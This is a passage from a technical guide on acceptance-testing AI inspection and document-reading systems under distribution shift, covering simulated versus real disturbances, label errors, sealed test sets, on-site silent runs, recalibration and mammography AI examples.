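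Suppliers can also train their systems to handle such copies. Heckler-Kram and colleagues report that the contest's entrants made extensive use of artificially altered training pictures. This is good practice, but if the supplier alters its training pictures with the same formula that the testers use, a good result shows mainly that the camera has learned that formula.

Transformed copies are more useful for finding failures. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in MVTec AD, the most widely used collection of product photographs for defect detection, with random textures. Popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 points, and their ranking sometimes changed. With transformed copies, a supplier can look for such weaknesses before the production line has to stop for a test.

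A generative model can also draw a cracked casting that never existed. Nobody can examine that casting under a microscope, so its label depends on the prompt. Generated images may also be too clean. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares image classifiers trained on real and on generated photographs. Simulated snow reduced one model's accuracy from 80% to 44% when it was trained on real photographs, and from 43% to 7% when it was trained on generated ones. The paper's explanation is that real photographs contain everyday flaws that the generated ones lacked. Generators have improved since 2024, but the foundry would have to check whether generated images of its own castings are still too clean.

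Good test data are easier to get for the warehouse. A program can fill in a delivery note with known quantities, and staff can print, crumple and stamp it, then photograph it with a phone. This gives the test real damage and a known correct answer. Only the layout and wording are artificial, so the test still needs some notes from actual senders.

### Common sets, minimal pairs and contrasting sets

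ISO's draft standard sorts test data by structure. A "common dataset" resembles the data expected in production. "Instance-level contrastive data" consist of pairs of samples that differ only in the disturbance. "Set-level contrastive data" consist of two separate collections, one from normal and one from abnormal conditions, which may differ in size and origin.

| Type | Example at the foundry | Question it can answer |
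|---|---|---|
| Common set | Castings from a week's production | How many errors does the camera make in ordinary work? |
| Minimal pairs | 200 castings, each photographed at 1,000 and at 400 lux | Does the dim light itself change the verdicts? |
| Contrasting sets | 200 castings of the standard alloy and 200 of the lighter one | How much worse is the result on the lighter alloy? |

Nobody can cast the same part in two alloys at once, so some conditions can only be tested with contrasting sets. These sets may also differ in other ways. If the lighter castings come from a newer mould that produces smaller pores, a higher miss rate may be due to the pores rather than the alloy. This doesn't affect acceptance, because the camera misses those defects either way, but it could lead the supplier to fix the wrong thing.

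Testers can also make a test set misleading by accident. If they photograph the good castings on Monday in bright light and the defective ones on Friday in dim light, an inspection system that responds only to brightness will appear to detect defects. Testers therefore need to include both good and defective castings under every condition.

ISO lists four ways to obtain the data: selecting examples, generating them, searching an existing archive for minimal pairs, and transforming existing data. It requires testers to document and justify their choice, which lets the other party raise specific objections.

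### Whether simulated noise predicts real shift

The foundry still needs to stage most disturbances, because simulated ones may not predict the effect of real ones. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues examined this for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, using 204 models and 213 test conditions. Models that withstood artificial damage to images were often little or no more robust to real differences between collections of photographs. Training on larger and more varied data helped in several cases but did not close the gap in performance between collections.

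Later results are more mixed. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each model's results on 15 kinds of simulated damage with those on photographs taken in real snow, fog and rain and at night. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the researchers concluded that simulation is a reliable stand-in for comparing models.

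Their results for single conditions are less encouraging:

| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a filter's name doesn't reliably show what it tests. The match was weakest for brightness, the condition the foundry cares about most. A correlation also shows only whether the same models do well in both tests. It could be perfect even if every model lost five points in the simulation and thirty in real fog. A correlation is therefore good enough for choosing between three suppliers, but not for deciding whether a camera misses at most 2% of defects.

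For industrial inspection, Baitieva and colleagues tried both kinds of disturbance on eight detection methods. For the simulated drift, they altered test images from three collections with one or two random changes each, such as blur, noise, shadows, different colours or a slight rotation. For the natural drift, they used AeBAD, a collection of photographs of aero-engine blades taken with different backgrounds, lighting and camera angles. The table gives the AUROC for five of the methods:

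| Method | Three collections, unaltered | With simulated drift | AeBAD, no drift | AeBAD, natural drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6% | 74.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| MMR | 91.2% | 65.2% | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| RD4AD | 90.7% | 48.6% | 80.7% | 77.0% |
| MSFlow | 87.9% | 53.6% | 62.2% | 50.7% |
| GLASS | 86.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 55.6% |

PatchCore ranked first of the eight detectors under simulated drift but third under natural drift. RD4AD ranked last under simulated drift, slightly worse than guessing, but second under natural drift, so a customer who chose by the simulated results would have rejected one of the better detectors for the blades.

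PatchCore lost 17 points in the simulated test and less than two in the natural one, but this doesn't prove that simulation exaggerates the losses. The two tests used different products with different defects, and nobody matched the strength of the simulated changes to the natural ones. PatchCore also scored only 22 points above guessing on the undisturbed blades, so its score had less room to fall. Even within the simulated test, the same set of changes lowered its score by 25.5 points on one collection and 7.7 on another.

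The rank correlation of the eight methods is only 0.33 between simulated and natural drift, but 0.83 between the blades without drift and the blades with natural drift. In this experiment, testing on the right product without drift was a better guide to the ranking under natural drift than testing on other products with simulated drift. But eight methods are few, and without RD4AD the correlation of 0.33 rises to 0.79. MMR's first place also calls for some caution, since the researchers who photographed the blades developed MMR too.

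Simulated tests can even lead to opposite conclusions about the same change to a system. Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, built a filter that ignores differences spread across a whole picture and keeps local ones. With the same artificial noise, the filter raised the AUROC from 74.2% to 98.7% on pictures of bottles but lowered the average from 98.8% to 89.3% on four other products. Under the real shift in the blade photographs, it raised the AUROC from 67.8% to 72.9%, though it made one of the four types of blade damage harder to find.

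The foundry can test whether artificially darkened pictures can replace pictures taken in dim light on its own line. It photographs 200 defective castings at 1,000 lux and again at 400 lux, then has software apply a formula that darkens the bright pictures to match the dim ones. Suppose the system misses 12 castings in the dim pictures that it caught in the bright ones. If it also misses 11 of those 12 in the darkened copies, the supplier can use the formula for further tests at 400 lux. If the darkened copies cause only three new misses, and only one of those is among the 12, the formula doesn't reproduce the effect of dim light well enough to use in these tests.

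### Photographs in unfamiliar light

Researchers in defect detection have also moved from artificial disturbances to real ones. The contest that Heckler-Kram and colleagues describe used artificially disturbed images in 2024 and switched to real changes of lighting in 2025. The 2025 images came from a new collection. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues introduced it in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025) because the best methods often scored less than a point apart on older collections. It has more than 8,000 images of eight products, including cans, vials and sheet metal. Each product is shown under at least four lighting conditions, which *SuperAD* (2025) lists as regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional light sources.

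One hidden test set contains pictures in the same light as the training images. Another shows the same scenes in a random mix of familiar and unfamiliar light. The comparison is therefore close to a set of minimal pairs, which the blade experiment was not. The score is F1 over pixels at a fixed cut-off, so it measures how precisely a system marks the defective area:

| System | Year | Familiar light | Mixed light |
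|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow, an older method | 2025 | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| ISVL, the contest winner | 2025 | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% |

Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB developed the SuperADD system (*SuperADD*, 2026). Its average score fell by only three points in mixed light. The score for rice didn't fall at all, but the score for cans fell from 11.6% to 0.4%, meaning the system found almost none of the defective area.

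Comparisons between collections are riskier. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) trained and tested one method on both the old and the new MVTec collection. Its AUROC for whole images was 99.7% on the old and 63.4% on the new. Light explains some of the drop, but the new collection also has different products and harder defects. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SPARC* that gaps between collections mix all of these effects. Comparing the two hidden sets isolates the effect of light better. With its default setting, the method in *Reproducing INP-Former* scored 34.5% for locating defects in familiar light and 28.5% in mixed light. A setting that had done worse on the old collection scored 34.0% in mixed light, so the configuration that worked best for a supplier elsewhere may not be the best at the customer's site.

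### Wrong labels

Testers compare the camera's result with a label written by a person. Baitieva and colleagues cite older research in which inspectors missed up to 25% of certain types of defect. With a limit of 2%, even a few wrong labels can affect the outcome of the test.

Let e be the share of castings labelled "defective" that are really good. The camera passes most of these, correctly, and the testers count each one as a miss:

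measured miss rate = (1 − e) × true miss rate + e × (1 − false-reject rate)

Wrong labels in the test data can make a camera fail even though it meets the limit. Suppose the limit is a 2% miss rate, and a camera misses 2% of defective parts and rejects 3% of good ones. If 1% of the parts labelled defective are actually good, the camera passes 97% of those, and the test counts them as misses. The measured miss rate is then 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 97%, or 2.95%. If slightly more than 2% of the defect labels were wrong, even a camera that never missed a defect would fail at the same false-reject rate.

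Labelling errors help the supplier when inspectors overlook the same defects as the camera. Suppose a collection contains 200 defective castings and the camera misses 10 of them, or 5%. The inspectors also overlooked 10 when they labelled the castings, including eight that the camera misses, because a faint pore is hard for both to detect. That leaves 190 castings labelled "defective", of which the camera misses two. The testers therefore measure a miss rate of 1.1% and accept the camera, although its actual miss rate on the collection is 5%.

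The usual remedy is a second reading, in which two inspectors label every casting independently and without seeing the camera's result. Their overall agreement rate can be misleading. If both reject the same 10 of 1,000 castings and each rejects another five that the other passes, they agree on 99% of the castings but on only half of the 20 that either of them rejected. Where they disagree, a microscope measurement should settle the label, rather than the more senior inspector's opinion. Some pores will measure 0.79 or 0.81 mm, too close to the 0.8 mm limit for the microscope to show reliably which side they are on. The parties can agree beforehand to report castings within a set band around the limit separately, but they should remember that production will contain such castings too.

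After a disappointing test, the supplier may ask to recheck the castings on which the camera and the label disagree. Rechecking only those castings can lower the camera's error count but never raise it, because it can't uncover the eight defects that the camera and the inspectors both missed. If the parties recheck the disagreements, they should also recheck a random sample of the castings on which the camera and the label agree.

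### Keeping the test set sealed

Test data leak when information about them reaches the supplier's development work. The simplest case is a casting that appears in both the training images and the test. Putting one casting in the training data and another from the same mould and afternoon in the test can be nearly as bad, because both show the mould's scratches. ISO asks for test sets that are as independent of the training data in content as is practical. The foundry should therefore split its photographs by mould and production week rather than at random, and the warehouse should split its notes by sender.

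Leakage can also happen without any test image entering the training data. Baitieva and colleagues criticise researchers who stop training when the test result peaks. In their own experiment, they chose the stopping point using a separate tenth of the training data, and one method's AUROC rose from 68.4% to 82.5%. A supplier who chose it on the test set could report as large a gain without knowing whether it would last. Choosing the decision cut-off carries the same risk. Roming and colleagues point out that the earlier system SuperAD took its cut-offs from test images and their labels. They set their own cut-offs on held-back, defect-free training images, which is also possible at a foundry.

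A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated attempts. If each retuned version of an inadequate camera has an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The organisers of the 2025 contest limited entrants to two submissions a week for a similar reason. They published the test images and hid only the labels. The foundry should hide both, because a supplier can learn a good deal about the site's light and surfaces from unlabelled images.

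The customer usually holds the test set because it already has the castings. The supplier may reasonably fear that the customer will slip in harder ones after watching the camera work. To prevent this, both can sign a plan in advance that fixes the number of castings for each type of defect and condition, the production weeks they come from, and a random draw. Both parties then seal the castings in a crate. For image files, the customer can calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a file, and give it to the supplier on the day of sealing. If the two sides don't trust each other, they can pay a testing laboratory to hold everything.

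If the system sends its inputs to the supplier's servers, as a hosted language model normally does, the first run reveals the sealed test set to the supplier. To prevent this, the parties need to run the system on a machine without a network connection or agree on a contract that forbids the supplier to store the inputs. Otherwise they should treat the set as used after the first run.

If the camera fails the test, the customer should show the supplier the castings it missed, because the supplier needs to see them. The test set then becomes development data, and a second test needs new castings. The cheapest way to get them is to collect enough castings for three sets at the start and divide them at random, so that the sets differ in difficulty only by chance. A reserve set still goes out of date, so if the foundry has changed its release agent since the castings were collected, some of the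 castings for the second test should come from recent production.

The supplier can still use other data from the site when the test set is sealed. Han and colleagues adjusted detectors with at most eight pictures of good parts from the new lot. This raised the AUROC of seven detectors by an average of 13.8 points on two datasets with real shifts, but made little difference on two without such shifts. A foundry can easily supply eight pictures of good castings, so it makes little sense to withhold them and then fail the camera for lack of adjustment.

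### Rare defects and confidential data

At two cracks a day, the foundry needs 50 working days to collect 100 of them, and it may need years to collect as many examples of a rarer defect. Castings returned by customers are a good source because they include defects that the inspectors missed. A sister plant may have more examples.

Defects made with a drill or a saw may not represent the real ones a foundry is missing. Zhang and colleagues' nails on valve bodies showed this risk, and results from methods that learn from artificial defects point the same way. In Baitieva and colleagues' comparison on the real defects of the VAD collection, three such methods reached an AUROC of 58%, 70% and 79%, against 88% for PatchCore, which uses no artificial defects. A saw cut may have sharper edges than a crack and be easier to see. Missed saw cuts are therefore a reason to worry, but a foundry whose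 camera finds them all should still compare that result with the camera's results on the few real cracks available before taking reassurance from it.

With only 15 real cracks, the parties can require the camera to find all of them, provided they don't report the result as a miss rate. The number of parts needed to estimate a miss rate has to be calculated separately.

Defect pictures are also commercially sensitive, and a carmaker may forbid the foundry to send photographs of its valve bodies off site. In that case the supplier can run the system at the plant, on a locked computer without a network connection, and take away only the list of verdicts. The supplier's engineers can look at the system's failures there.

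The warehouse's delivery notes contain prices, names and signatures. Blacking these out would leave pages full of black bars, which are unfamiliar inputs for the model. Staff can instead reprint the notes with invented names and prices, damage them in the same way as the originals and scan them. They should also run some of the originals on an offline machine to check that the model makes errors equally often on both sets.

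MVTec AD 2 is public, but MVTec prohibits its commercial use, so a supplier would need permission before using it in an acceptance test. The dataset also contains no castings.

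## How the test is run at the site

The sealed castings should stay in their crate until the camera hangs over the foundry's belt, runs the software that the foundry will use and has its decision cut-off set for the foundry's light. A test that starts earlier measures a system that nobody is going to operate. (All figures for the foundry and the warehouse below are invented.)

The Australian government has written instructions for its own agencies on testing AI, including AI they buy. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), agencies must keep test data separate from development data, test whether people can control the system, and check that it logs errors and changes. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate* page adds that a purchased system may have to be installed and connected at the buyer's premises before formal testing can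 start. These instructions don't bind a foundry, and they contain no limits or sample sizes. They are still a good checklist, and a foundry could turn them into a plan like this:

| Week | Step | The parties go on if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freeze the version and settings, and replay factory images | The installed machine reproduces the factory scores |
| 2 | Compare site images with the supplier's | They have found the reason for any large difference |
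| 2 to 5 | Run the camera silently beside the inspectors | It runs without breakdowns and its reject rate is plausible |
| 6 | Recalibrate on separate castings, then freeze again | Both have signed the new settings |
| 7 | Open the crate, run all twelve test conditions and test the hand-over to a person | |
| 8 | Classify the failures and decide | |

### Freezing the version

The Digital Transformation Agency uses the term "formal testing" only for a system with a fixed version. For the foundry's camera, the signed list should include the exposure time, the lamp setting, the camera's image-processing software, the processor and the decision cut-off as well as the model's version number, because they all affect the verdicts.

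The testers can check within minutes whether the freeze holds. One tester moves the cut-off from 50 to 55 and checks that the log records the change, the time and the tester's name. The tester then enters 500, which the system should refuse with a clear message. The Digital Transformation Agency requires such checks wherever a system has calibration settings.

Some systems keep learning during operation, so their behaviour can change without an update. The supplier must say whether its system does this and, if so, turn the learning off for the test. The warehouse has a similar problem if its supplier rents the language model from another company, which may replace the model at any time. The warehouse's contract should name a dated version of the model, the exact instructions sent with each page, and the scanner settings. If the model's owner won't promise to keep that version available, the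 warehouse can at least run the same 50 notes with known contents every Monday and check whether the answers change.

### Reproducing the factory results

The installed camera may use a smaller processor than the one in the supplier's laboratory. Many such processors save time by calculating with less precise numbers. An 8-bit number, for example, can take only 256 values, so the processor rounds the model's intermediate results. Rounding makes no difference for most castings, because they score far from the cut-off, but it can change the result for the few that score close to it.

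The testers replay stored factory images on the installed machine and compare the scores with the original ones. Suppose they replay 2,000 images, 200 of which show defects, and five verdicts change. If four of the five are defects that now score just below the cut-off, the miss rate has risen by two percentage points, which is the foundry's entire allowance.

Replaying image files tests only the computer and its software. The testers therefore also use the installed camera to rephotograph 50 castings that the supplier photographed at the factory. If the replayed images get the same scores as before but the new photographs don't, the cause of the difference is in the lamp, the lens or the camera's image processing.

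Changes to image processing are easy to overlook because they often come in routine updates that sharpen edges or smooth out grain. In British breast screening, *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) found a range of processing versions and settings across 498 X-ray systems. The auditors did not measure the effect on AI, but they warn hospitals that a supplier's training images are likely to predate the hospital's current set-up and may differ from the images it produces.

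### Comparing site images with the supplier's

The next comparison needs no labels and can start on the first day of production. In a two-sample test, the testers ask whether two collections could plausibly come from the same source. For a single property such as brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two curves:

D = largest value of | F_site(t) − F_supplier(t) | over all brightness values t

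F(t) is the share of pictures with a brightness of at most t. If 70% of the site's pictures and 40% of the supplier's are darker than some value, D is at least 0.30. With 1,000 pictures on each side, chance produces a gap above 0.06 about 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.30 is clearly not due to chance.

With 10,000 pictures in each collection, even a gap of 0.02 is statistically significant, but it is too small to justify stopping a project. The test also handles only one property at a time, so checking 20 properties at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average when both collections come from the same source.

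Testers can compare whole pictures by training a small classifier to tell the supplier's pictures from the site's. They label 1,000 pictures "supplier" and 1,000 "site", train the classifier on half of them, and test it on the other 1,000. If the collections are alike, it will get about 50% right. It would rarely score above 53% by chance, so a score of 90% means that the collections differ.

The testers should then look at the pictures the classifier classified with the highest confidence. It may be relying on the darker alloy or on the date in the corner of the supplier's pictures. They should also take the two halves from different days and moulds, because otherwise the classifier may be recognising the scratches of one mould.

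### Why a difference does not show a loss

If the foundry replaces its grey conveyor belt with a green one, the classifier will tell old pictures from new ones almost perfectly, but the inspection camera may still find as many defects as before. The miss rate can also rise sharply when the pictures stay the same, if the definition of a defect becomes stricter.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. In the sixth week of simulated operation, a data fault removed a substantial share of the subscriber profiles. Any comparison of inputs would flag this fault, but repairing it would have improved the predictions very little. A fault in the payment records, flagged in the same week, did much more harm.

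The comparison is therefore most useful for choosing what to test. If the pictures that stand out all show a film of release agent, the parties should make sure the sealed set includes castings with that film.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling is expensive, so a supplier may offer to estimate the camera's accuracy from unlabelled production. One way is to use the system's own confidence. If the camera gives each casting a probability of being defective, then

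estimated miss rate = sum of the probabilities of passed castings / sum of the probabilities of all castings

Suppose the camera passes 9,605 castings in a day, with an average defect probability of 0.02%, and rejects 395, with an average of 25%. The passed castings then include about 1.9 defective ones and the rejected castings about 98.8, so the estimated miss rate is 1.9%.

This estimate is reliable only if the system's probabilities are accurate at the site. If the lighter alloy makes cracks invisible to the camera, the system will give cracked castings the same 0.02% probability as good ones, and the estimate will stay at 1.9% no matter how many cracks the system misses.

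A second method, importance weighting, starts from old images with known labels and gives more weight to those that resemble the site's. The classifier from the previous comparison can supply the weights. If it gives a picture the probability c of coming from the site, and both collections are equally large, then

weight = c / (1 − c)

Suppose 10% of the supplier's castings are of the lighter alloy, compared with 30% at the foundry. Each lighter casting then counts three times and each standard one 0.78 times. If the system misses 4% of defects in lighter castings and 1% in standard ones, and defects are equally common in both alloys, the estimated miss rate rises from 1.3% to 1.9%. This estimate is correct only if a picture labelled "good" in the supplier's collection would also be labelled "good" at the site. The collection must also contain everything that occurs at the site, because weighting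 can't correct for an alloy that is missing from it.

### Counterfactual model testing

Leest and colleagues examined what happens when such assumptions fail. At the streaming service, recorded listening can drop because subscribers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a fault lost the records of people who listen as much as ever. The inputs look the same in both cases. A foundry has the same problem when its pictures get darker, because either the alloy or the lamp may have changed.

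The researchers simulated both causes and compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs new cases with labelled old ones and takes over their labels. The table shows by how much each method misjudged the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
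| Half the listening records are lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for one cause but does worse than using no method for the other. When both causes occurred together, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on old, labelled data. They damage the old records in the same way as the new ones, weight them to match the present mix of subscribers, and run the model on them. The test is "counterfactual" because it shows how the model would have done on cases with known outcomes under today's conditions. They can also leave out one fault at a time to estimate how much repairing it would improve the model's results.

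Their method's estimates were usually more accurate than the others'. On twelve public data sets with missing values, its estimates of F1 were off by 2.6 points on average, compared with 4.0 for weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. At the streaming service, the error was 6.8 points. In a twelve-week simulation there, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled.

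These experiments used tables of data and simulated faults, and in most of them the researchers assumed that somebody had already identified every fault. An estimate that is off by several percentage points would be useless for deciding whether a camera meets a limit of 2%. The foundry would also need labels to check the assumptions, and with labels it can measure the miss rate directly. The estimates are more useful after acceptance, because they can show which castings an inspector should check first.

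A foundry can also send the same labelled castings past the camera again in today's light, whereas a streaming service can't replay a subscriber's last month under different conditions. The staged test conditions use real photographs taken this way.

### Running silently beside the inspectors

During the silent run, the camera records a verdict on every casting while the inspectors go on sorting as before. The inspectors shouldn't see these verdicts, which could influence their own. Where no complete specification exists, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests comparing the system with the existing process, including manual work.

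The inspectors' verdicts can be wrong, however. If they miss 5% of defects, about 100 bad castings get past them in 20 working days, and a camera that rejects those castings will seem wrong. Someone therefore has to examine the castings on which the inspectors and the camera disagree, along with a random sample of those that both passed.

Hospitals have good reasons to run AI silently first, and the professional guidance *ESR Essentials* (2025) recommends testing it locally even if it carries the European CE mark. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues show why in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). They tested a Google system that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall a woman for further examination. Britain's National Health Service has two people read every mammogram.

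The system did well on old images. Among 115,973 women, mostly screened in 2015 and 2016, it found more cancers than the first human reader and recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with the reader's 5.5%. The researchers then ran it silently at 12 London screening sites, which belong to two screening services. After about two weeks they looked at the recall rates and adjusted the cut-off:

| | AI, first period | First reader, first period | AI, after adjustment | First reader, after adjustment |
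|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

In live use, the original cut-off would have recalled two to three times as many women as the first reader did. The system still ranked the images as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so a supplier that reported only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

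In the old data, the system had already recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer type of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% on the older type from the same maker. This barely raised the average because the newer machine accounted for only 4,692 cases and the older one for 77,840. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift partly to newer machines and partly to changes in the patients and in the human readers, who had become more selective.

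The correction only partly worked. The researchers wanted the system's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 barely met this target, while service 2 was still 5.3 points above it. The silent run also provides little evidence about missed cancers, because it included only 73 cancers, and the researchers would have liked it to last longer than eight weeks.

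A silent run can't show how people behave once the system's verdicts take effect. The Australian standard therefore requires agencies to introduce a system in phases. The foundry could let the camera sort one product type for a week before it sorts the others.

### Recalibration with a few site samples

If the foundry's camera rejects 900 castings a day in the silent run instead of the expected 395, the supplier can take a few hundred site castings that are not in the crate, have them labelled, and raise the cut-off. This is the simplest recalibration, and Kelly and colleagues used it.

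Changing the cut-off can't repair a system that ranks the site's images badly. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine in Switzerland. With one shared cut-off, the system flagged 23.5% of the images from a Siemens machine and found 90.5% of the cancers. On a Philips machine, it flagged 5.0% and found 65.7%. A separate cut-off for the Philips machine raised the share of cancers found to 77.1%, but the radiologists had found 94.3%. The Philips figures are rough because they are based on only 35 cancers. Still, the system did poorly even though Blum and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same images they used to measure the results, which makes performance look better than it is. They recommend separate cut-offs, or even giving up AI on some machines.

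If the ranking is the problem, the supplier can try to adjust how the system processes the images. SPARC, a method Han and colleagues published in August 2026, does this without changing the model, using images of up to eight good parts from the site. The detector divides each image into small cells and describes each cell with a long list of numbers. SPARC compares the lists for the same cell across the good parts and finds the directions in which they differ. Since all these parts are good, it treats those differences as harmless and removes them from later images before the detector scores them.

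Their average gain of 13.8 points in AUROC hides large differences, as three of the detectors show:

| Detector | MVTec AD 2, changed light | Engine blades, changed light, background and angle | VisA, no deliberate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 68.7% → 83.6% | 64.1% → 66.3% | 94.3% → 93.9% |
| AnomalyDINO | 71.7% → 82.0% | 71.7% → 73.5% | 95.3% → 93.7% |
| SubspaceAD | 70.9% → 85.8% | 73.6% → 88.1% | 98.1% → 98.2% |

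The gain depends on the adjustment method as well as the extra pictures. On three detectors, SPARC gained 12.9 points, while older adjustment methods with the same eight pictures gained at most 1.8. SPARC still improved the average AUROC when three of the eight supposedly good parts were defective, but fewer than three were enough to make the detectors worse at locating defects.

SPARC compares pictures cell by cell, so the parts need to lie in nearly the same position each time. It can also do harm if good parts naturally vary in the same way as defective ones. A change shared by all eight pictures doesn't show up in the differences between them, so the foundry should photograph parts from different batches and at different times of day.

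*NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, August 2026) needs no pictures from the site. The method alters the brightness, colour and background of good training pictures by computer, measures how the model's description of each picture changes, and filters out changes in those directions so that they don't affect the detector. On the engine blades, NFAD reached an AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 84.6% for the best of eight other methods. Most of that score comes from the underlying detector, which reached 86.7% without the filter. NFAD did better with changed backgrounds (95.6%) and changed light (91.7%) than with a changed camera angle (86.0%), which the computer alterations did not include.

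A supplier can build NFAD in before delivery, so strictly speaking it is not recalibration. This helps if the customer can't release any pictures. SPARC can respond to site conditions that nobody thought to simulate. The two methods' blade results are not directly comparable because the researchers tested differently. Even uncorrected PatchCore scored 64.1% in one study and 68.5% in the other.

After either correction the scores have a new scale, so the supplier has to set the cut-off again.

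A recalibrated camera must be tested on the sealed castings, which were not used to recalibrate it. With 100 labelled defective castings, the supplier can always set the cut-off between the second-lowest and third-lowest scores, so that the camera misses exactly two of them. The resulting 2% miss rate doesn't show whether the cut-off works on other castings.

### The disturbed conditions and the hand-over

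After the second freeze, the parties open the crate. If it contains 200 defective and 200 good castings, photographing each one under all twelve test conditions produces 4,800 pictures. At five seconds per picture, this takes just under seven hours, plus the time for changing the lamps and smearing the lens.

The testers mix good and defective castings at random and read the light meter before and after every run, because lamps change as they warm up. Running the normal condition both first and last helps reveal changes during the day. If the two results differ noticeably, the runs in between are suspect. The warehouse should run each of its notes through the system several times, as the Digital Transformation Agency suggests for systems whose answers vary.

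Next, the testers check how the camera behaves outside its operating domain. Below 400 lux, it should stop sorting and divert every casting to an inspector. The testers lower the light slowly and record when the camera reacts and how many castings it has sorted by then. They should also cause faults deliberately, which the Australian standard calls fault injection, by unplugging the light meter, covering the lens and switching off the camera's computer. It would be dangerous if the belt kept running after the computer crashed and carried uninspected castings into the bin for good ones.

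Inspectors also have to be able to handle the castings the system diverts to them. A lamp failure sends them all 10,000 castings a day, and one inspector can check 400 a day. Within an hour, the diverted castings would use up one inspector's capacity for the day, so the foundry needs a rule for slowing or stopping the line, and the test should rehearse a lamp failure. The testers can hide 20 castings with known defects among the diverted ones to see whether a hurried inspector still finds them.

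### Recording and classifying failures

For every casting, the log should contain the picture, the score, the verdict, the software version and the light reading. Without these, supplier and customer will argue about the cause of each failure from memory. They should agree on the classes before the test:

| Class | Example | Counts against the supplier | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict inside the domain | Camera passes a 1.1 mm pore at 600 lux | Yes | Supplier receives the picture after the test |
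| Failed hand-over | Camera keeps sorting at 350 lux | Yes | Repair, then repeat the hand-over test |
| Installation fault | Loose lens blurs every picture | Only if the supplier fitted the lens | Repair, then repeat the run |
| Error by the testers | Lamp set to 350 lux instead of 600 | No | Repeat the run |
| Wrong label | Pore in a "defective" casting measures 0.6 mm | No | Correct the label and recheck a sample of the others |

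The supplier has an incentive to move misses from the first row to the third or fourth. Two rules limit this. A wrong verdict counts against the system unless a measurement from the time of the run shows that something else was at fault. If the parties declare a run invalid, they discard all its verdicts, including the correct ones, so that the supplier can't keep the good results and repeat only the bad ones.

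### Repeating a failed test

An inadequate camera may eventually pass by luck, so the contract should state how many times the supplier may repeat the test. With three sealed sets, the foundry can allow two repeats. If the camera fails a third time, the foundry can cancel the purchase or negotiate a lower price for a system that does less.

Repeating the test makes sense only if the supplier has found a cause for the failure and changed something. The repeat should cover all twelve conditions, even if the camera failed in just one, because a fix for one condition can make another worse. For example, a lower cut-off may find more defects in dim light but reject too many good castings in normal light. The limit on attempts should apply to the customer too, so that a foundry that regrets the purchase can't ask for another test after the camera has passed.

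### How long to test

The length of the silent run depends on how long the site takes to go through its usual changes. The foundry's run should include at least one night shift, several lens cleanings, a change of mould, a delivery of new release agent and a batch of the lighter alloy. Four weeks may be enough for that, but rare defects take longer. At two cracks a day, only about 40 would pass the camera in four weeks.

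Hospitals need a much longer silent run in breast screening, because screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), describe an eight-month silent run in Birmingham, during which the human readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer.

No supplier will wait a year for payment so that the camera can be tested in every season. The testers can reproduce December lighting in June, but they may not think of the moisture that forms on cold castings when someone opens the hall door. The parties can accept the system in June and agree to a shorter second test in winter, with part of the price depending on the result.

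### Changes that call for a new test

An accepted system can stop meeting its limits even if nobody has changed the model. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review, describes a British screening programme in which the AI recalled 48.3% of women at the supplier's cut-off and 13.0% after local calibration. The recall rate then roughly tripled after the manufacturer upgraded the X-ray machines' software, so the programme needed a separate cut-off for each software version. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) found that the make of the X-ray machine had an extreme effect on the cut-off, and suggests recalibrating after any change of equipment.

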